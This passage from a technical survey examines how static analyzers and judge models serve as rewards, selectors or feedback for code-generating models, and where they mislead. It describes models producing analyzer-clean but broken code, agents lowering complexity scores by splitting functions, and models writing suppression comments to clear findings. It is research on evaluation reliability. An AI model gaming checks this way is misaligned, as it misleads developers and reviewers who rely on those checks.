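CodeQL did not cause overoptimization here. The hidden tests showed an improvement of about eight tasks, slightly more than CodeQL's count. Its findings led to real repairs, but there were too few of them. Five rounds of revision put much less pressure on an analyzer than 50 passes through the training tasks, so this result doesn't conflict with the decline in training.

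The judge probably failed for a different reason, which is that it often flags secure code. In a separate measurement, GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled about half of the secure cases insecure when given only the source code, and 24% when given the record of an attack instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) also reports a false positive rate of nearly 50% for two open models. In one case, a model reported a logging problem in a program that didn't log anything. Repairs based on such false positives can break working code. With the judge's feedback, the joint pass rate rose from 64% to 88% for Python but fell from 67% to 48% for C++.

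FALCON's gains were also smaller in real projects. On the 186 tasks of SusVibes, with three agent systems and up to five rounds of repair, it raised the average share of tasks that met the security criteria by three to five percentage points, depending on the model. The best model met them on only about 25% of the tasks. Finding the right attack is harder when a flaw depends on code spread across a repository.

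### Clean reports on programs that don't work

Tessa and colleagues show the effect of using analyzers to judge programs that may not run. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, none of which uses reinforcement learning, on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks whose tests check both function and security.

| Method | No CodeQL findings | No Bandit findings | Working and secure according to the tests | Not functional |
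|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. Much of that gap comes from code that doesn't work, so the ratio doesn't measure how often analyzers miss vulnerabilities. One program from PromSec crashed because it tried to read a web request as if it were a dictionary. CodeQL reported no security flaw in that program, and it may not have had one. Another PromSec program generated an encryption key correctly but never defined the function that the task required.

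In a third example, the task was to read a login token without unsafe use of Python's `pickle` module, which can execute code hidden in the data. SVEN's program used `pickle`, which Bandit reported but CodeQL did not. A policy trained on CodeQL's results alone would have received the full quality reward for that program.

Optimising for clean reports did not protect PromSec against misleading prompts. Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in comments, for example changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". The share of programs without CodeQL findings rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share that passed the joint tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%.

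The exact numbers need some caution. Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter measure that requires a program to satisfy both analyzers, GPT-4o and the tests. Its results should never be higher than those for the tests alone, but SafeCoder scores 10.2% on the stricter measure and 3.0% on the tests alone. The joint comparison also leaves out the original models, so it can't show how much of the broken code the security methods caused.

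### Maintenance problems that code metrics miss

Maintainability rewards can have similar blind spots. Linters and related tools measure properties such as the number of branches in a function, and Robeyns and Aitchison's quality reward includes two complexity tools. Patel, Hou and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict how well an agent can build on existing code (*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, 2026).

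Patel and colleagues took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real software projects and removed the bodies of some functions. An agent rewrote the missing code, and they kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests and had not already solved the next task. The same agent then attempted that next task twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

The experiment used four models, which gives 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of them, by up to 13.1 percentage points, better in three, and equally well in one. Each agent attempted each task only once per starting version, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

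Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases where the agent succeeded from one starting version of the code and failed from the other. Differences in complexity, verbosity or length between the two starting versions did not predict which one would lead to success, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Changes in how the starting code checked its input or handled errors were more clearly associated with the outcome. With such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Larger edits in the second task and easier tasks also favoured the human version. Together, all the factors explained only a small part of the outcomes. A language model identified the changes in error handling, though a second model gave similar results.

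One typical change is to read a missing attribute as `None` where the human code would raise an error. In the web shop, the agent might replace `order.customer` with:

```
getattr(order, "customer", None)
```

The code is no more complex and passes the existing tests, but a later function may now receive `None` and fail far from the original mistake. A reward for low complexity wouldn't discourage this change, and a linter reward could even encourage it, because Pylint would no longer report an error if `order` lacks the attribute.

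## Using the analyzer during generation instead of in training

A developer can use an analyzer with a code model without training the model. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n programs for the same task, and the system discards those that fail the available tests and keeps the remaining one with the best analyzer report. In a feedback loop, the model instead receives the analyzer's findings and revises its program. A training reward takes more work to set up than either method, so it should achieve something they can't.

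In principle, an analyzer can find a safe program among several samples without any further training. Suppose a model writes `count_orders` safely, with a query parameter, 25% of the time. The chance that at least one sample is safe is then 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, with four samples and 99% with 16. If the model writes the safe version only 1% of the time, these chances fall to 4% and 15%. Training can help more in such cases because it can make a rare good program common, while sampling can only choose among programs the model already writes. Feeding the analyzer's report back to the model can also produce a repair that it rarely writes unprompted, because the report identifies the fault and the line.

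### Sampling, feedback and training on equal budgets

Kadam compared these uses on four models, with a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 model calls per program, including calls for reviews and revisions. Best-of-n kept the samples that passed the public tests (the examples in the task description) and ranked them by their findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, which checks for vulnerable libraries. The feedback loop showed the model up to three findings per round, security findings first. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer findings.

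Kadam trained only the two Gemma models, using three methods that all combined tests with analyzers. Supervised fine-tuning imitated programs that passed the tests and had no analyzer findings. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, favoured the passing program with fewer findings. Only the third method, GRPO, used the analyzers in a reward, which it gave to programs that passed the tests without findings. Kadam did not train any model on an analyzer reward alone, because Yao and colleagues had already shown that this could lead to trivial code.

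The trained models also wrote four programs per task and used the same ranking, so comparing them with best-of-four shows what training adds to sampling. Each cell below gives maintainability issues per thousand lines, a judge model's score from 1 to 5, and the percentage of HumanEval+ tasks solved.

| Method | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 21.4 / 4.30 / 96.4 | 29.2 / 3.55 / 81.3 | 26.5 / 3.74 / 96.1 | 28.9 / 3.96 / 89.2 |
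| Best of four | 15.3 / 4.73 / 98.1 | 21.8 / 3.92 / 84.9 | 19.2 / 4.48 / 94.0 | 20.7 / 4.27 / 86.4 |
| Feedback loop, up to four calls | 7.8 / 4.53 / 90.2 | 11.3 / 3.75 / 84.9 | 10.2 / 3.94 / 86.1 | 10.8 / 3.84 / 84.1 |
| GRPO, then best of four | not trained | not trained | 12.9 / 4.51 / 88.3 | 14.0 / 4.44 / 92.9 |

The feedback loop removed about half of the issues that remained after best-of-four, more than GRPO did. It had a similar effect on nine other current models. The loop therefore works better than training for someone who only needs clean reports, and it leaves the model unchanged. But the issue counts come from SonarQube, which imports the reports of the same analyzers that drove the loop.

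The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-four on all four models, but higher than a single program on three of them. By this judge's scores, feedback usually improved on a first attempt, but using the calls for more attempts worked better. A second judge from another company also preferred best-of-four on three models. Human raters scored the loop's code only 0.14 points lower, which is within the margin of error.

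On security, too, the loop had fewer analyzer findings than best-of-four but no measurable advantage on independent benchmarks. On 470 programming requests from Stack Overflow, SonarQube found security issues in 14% to 16% of the loop's programs and 31% to 38% of best-of-four's. On CWEval, the loop was ahead by 0.9 to 5.0 points, within the margin of error for each model. On BaxBench, which attacks complete applications, the two methods didn't differ measurably. GRPO also had no measurable advantage over best-of-four on either benchmark.

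Best-of-four sampling alone raised the share of BaxBench applications that were both working and secure by about seven percentage points on each of the three open models. Some of this gain may come from discarding programs that failed the public tests. Simply asking for high-quality code, with one call per program, increased the number of maintainability issues on all four models.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the feedback loop, which stops when it has nothing left to fix. Kadam estimates that the techniques with repeated revisions used about 60% of their budget on average. Another comparison, on Gemma 4 31B, tested ten published training methods, most of which generate a single program per task. Seven beat the untrained model's single program on the qualities they targeted, but only three beat best-of-two, and none beat best-of-n with about four calls. Some of these methods aim at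 speed and don't use analyzers, so the result is about training for code quality in general.

### Broken revisions that pass the gate

Gemma 4 31B's solve rate on HumanEval+ was 9.9 percentage points lower with the feedback loop than with a single program. Opus lost 6.2 points and the other Gemma model 5.1, while gpt-oss-120b gained 3.6. The losses occurred even though the loop rejected any revision that failed the public tests.

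But a few public tests can't check everything. Suppose the only public test for `count_orders` checks that Alice has three orders. A revision that crashes for customers without orders would pass, and the loop would keep it if it had one fewer finding than the original. The hidden tests in HumanEval+ can expose such mistakes.

The analyzer may not have caused the whole loss. Gemma 4 31B lost 11.1 points with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyzer. As with the fine-tuned models, part of the drop may come from HumanEval+ tasks in the training data, or from a score near 96% having more room to fall than to rise. On newer contest problems, the feedback loop made no measurable difference to correctness. On DeepSWE, a set of tasks in real code repositories, Opus fell from 75.2% to 66.2% with the loop, a loss too large to attribute to chance. The other three main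 models showed no measurable change there.

Earlier studies in Kadam's review also had mixed results. In a user study of the repair system CORE, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL. But a loop based on Pylint and Bandit, using a gate that checked the program's overall fitness, raised correctness from 38% to 48%.

Kadam's work is a single-author preprint funded by the author's employer, Cerby. The two main human raters were the author and a colleague. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a tested model and a judge. It also screened studies for the literature review, but errors there would affect the review's statistics more than these experiments. The maintainability scores include programs that don't work, so a method that breaks code could look better than it should. Most of the tasks ask for short Python functions, and the training results come from two closely related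 models.

### Findings inserted while the model writes

Feedback loops usually run the analyzer after the program is finished. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tests two methods that intervene earlier, running Semgrep each time the model completes a line if the code so far can be parsed.

Suppose Semgrep reports the concatenation on line 7 of `count_orders`. In the first method, Steering, the system deletes that line and everything after it. It adds the finding and a recommended fix to the user's request, and the model continues from line 6. If the same finding appears again, the model starts over, because an earlier decision, such as the choice of library, may be the cause. In the second method, Comment, the system instructs the model to introduce each block of code with a comment. After a finding, the system returns to the last such comment before the flagged line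 and inserts a promise to avoid the problem.

The researchers compared these methods with Self-Refine and with FDSP, which gives the model Bandit's report on a finished program and tries several repairs. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks. The last column gives the number of output tokens relative to writing one program without guidance.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and has no findings | Tokens |
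|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. It did almost as well as FDSP with less than a fifth of the tokens. Self-Refine did nearly as well without any analyzer, so the analyzer may have helped mainly by reducing the tokens needed for the improvement. However, steering took 9.6 times as long as unguided generation, because the system had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the model after each interruption.

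Steering looks far more successful when judged by findings alone. The share of working programs without findings rose by 47 points, about four times the gain in programs that both worked and were secure. Across three models and four analyzer-guided methods, the first measure improved significantly in all 12 comparisons and the second in only two.

RiskyPy is also a favourable test, because it includes only tasks where an analyzer had flagged a model's solution. A language model judged whether the programs worked and were secure. Two experts agreed on the security of only 33 of 50 programs, and the model agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

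None of the methods significantly increased the share of programs that were both working and secure for the two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 72 billion parameters). The difficulty of the repair seems to matter. Replacing an XML parser with a safer one usually changes only a line or two, and Steering helped the larger Qwen model slightly in these cases. Removing `eval`, which runs text as Python code, can require a new design. When Semgrep reported `eval`, Steering led DeepSeek to a working and secure program in 21 of 33 cases and never broke a working one. With the larger Qwen model, it succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke a working program in 23.

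### Findings that contradict the task

The applications in BaxBench must accept connections from outside their container, so the task requires the model to use the network address `0.0.0.0`. Semgrep reports this address as a risk. Steering instructed the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models still removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases.

The resulting server typically accepts connections only from inside its own container, so neither the functional tests nor the attacks can reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully attacked dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

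Models don't follow every mistaken finding. In tasks that involved fetching user-supplied URLs, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour about half the time. But telling models to put the task first was not enough to stop them from following mistaken findings. The researchers recommend removing findings that conflict with the task before the model sees them, or letting the model keep flagged code if it can justify this from the task description.

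Running the functional tests and rejecting revisions that fail them would also catch the broken servers. Gating the training reward on those tests would have the same effect.

### Complexity reports for coding agents

Coding agents often build on their own earlier work, so timely feedback could stop a problem from spreading. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this with cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function (for simple code, the number of decisions plus one). After every turn that changed code, the agent received a list of the changed functions with complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions just as often, but no measurements.

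The main outcome was erosion, the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions:

`erosion = (sum of c · √n for functions with c > 10) / (sum of c · √n for all functions)`

Here c is a function's complexity and n is its number of lines, without blank lines and comments.

On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend a program through several rounds of new requirements, complexity reports reduced erosion almost to zero for all four models tested. Three had erosion of 0.43 to 0.70 in the control group. The fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, was already at 0.05 because the general reminder alone had lowered its erosion by 0.38. Without the control group, this drop would have looked like an effect of the reports. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries, the reports lowered erosion by 0.07 to 0.27.

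An agent can reduce erosion without simplifying anything. A function with ten decisions and 36 lines has a complexity of 11, so it contributes 11 · √36 = 66 to both sums. If the rest of the program consists of small functions that also contribute 66, erosion is 0.5. If the agent then splits the large function into two with five decisions each, the program still makes the same ten decisions. But both new functions have a complexity of 6, which satisfies the report, and erosion falls to 0.

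Chapados and colleagues checked for this by moving the code of functions called only once back to where they were called. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion then remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3% to 46% on Commit0. Splitting functions therefore seems to explain much of the improvement. Splitting can be useful, because a well-named function is easier to understand than a long block of code, but the erosion score doesn't distinguish a sensible split from an arbitrary one. The agents also simplified some code. On SlopCodeBench, total branching fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models.

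Adding reports on untested lines as well as complexity had no detectable effect on hidden-test results for any individual model. But the estimates were imprecise, and on each benchmark at least one model could have lost six points or more. One analysis that combined the models suggested a small loss on SlopCodeBench. The experiment also didn't test whether simpler code helps an agent with later changes. Patel and colleagues did, and found no clear link between complexity and an agent's success on the next task.

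### Cost, deployment and gaming

The three uses need the analyzer at different times:

| Use of the analyzer | Extra work for each program | Needed at deployment? | What a wrong report can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | none | no | teach the model a bad habit |
| Best-of-n | n − 1 more programs | yes | select a worse program |
| Feedback | one or more partial or full revisions | yes | cause a harmful revision |

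Training saves money only if the model writes enough programs afterwards. Suppose a training run costs $500 and each attempt at a program costs one cent to generate. A trained model that needs one attempt instead of four saves three cents per program, so the training recovers its cost after about 17,000 programs. These prices are invented, and the calculation assumes that the trained model's single attempt is as good as the untrained model's best of four. Kadam's comparison of published methods suggests that it often is not.

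Running the analyzer at deployment is a small burden for a project that already runs one on every change, and it lets the project add or remove rules without retraining the model. Training with the analyzer makes more sense when code must appear immediately, as in an editor's suggestions, or when the analyzer is too slow to run on every program.

All three uses can favor code that scores well only because the analyzer made a mistake. If 1% of a model's programs look ideal except for a flaw that the analyzer misses, the chance of getting at least one of them is about 4% in a group of four and 15% in a group of 16. The ranking will tend to pick that program. In Kadam's experiments, larger samples kept lowering the number of maintainability issues, but HumanEval+ scores fell on both Gemma models. Unlike training, sampling doesn't make the flaw more common in future programs.

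Feedback doesn't change the model either, but it gives the model more information about how to clear a finding. For example, the model can use the rule name in a report to write a precise suppression comment. A feedback loop therefore needs the same protection against suppression comments as training. Feedback can also lead to real repairs, as Le and colleagues found when they gave a model CodeQL's findings. But with Steering on RiskyPy, 9% to 12% of cases ended with a working program that no longer triggered the rule yet was still insecure, sometimes because of a different flaw.
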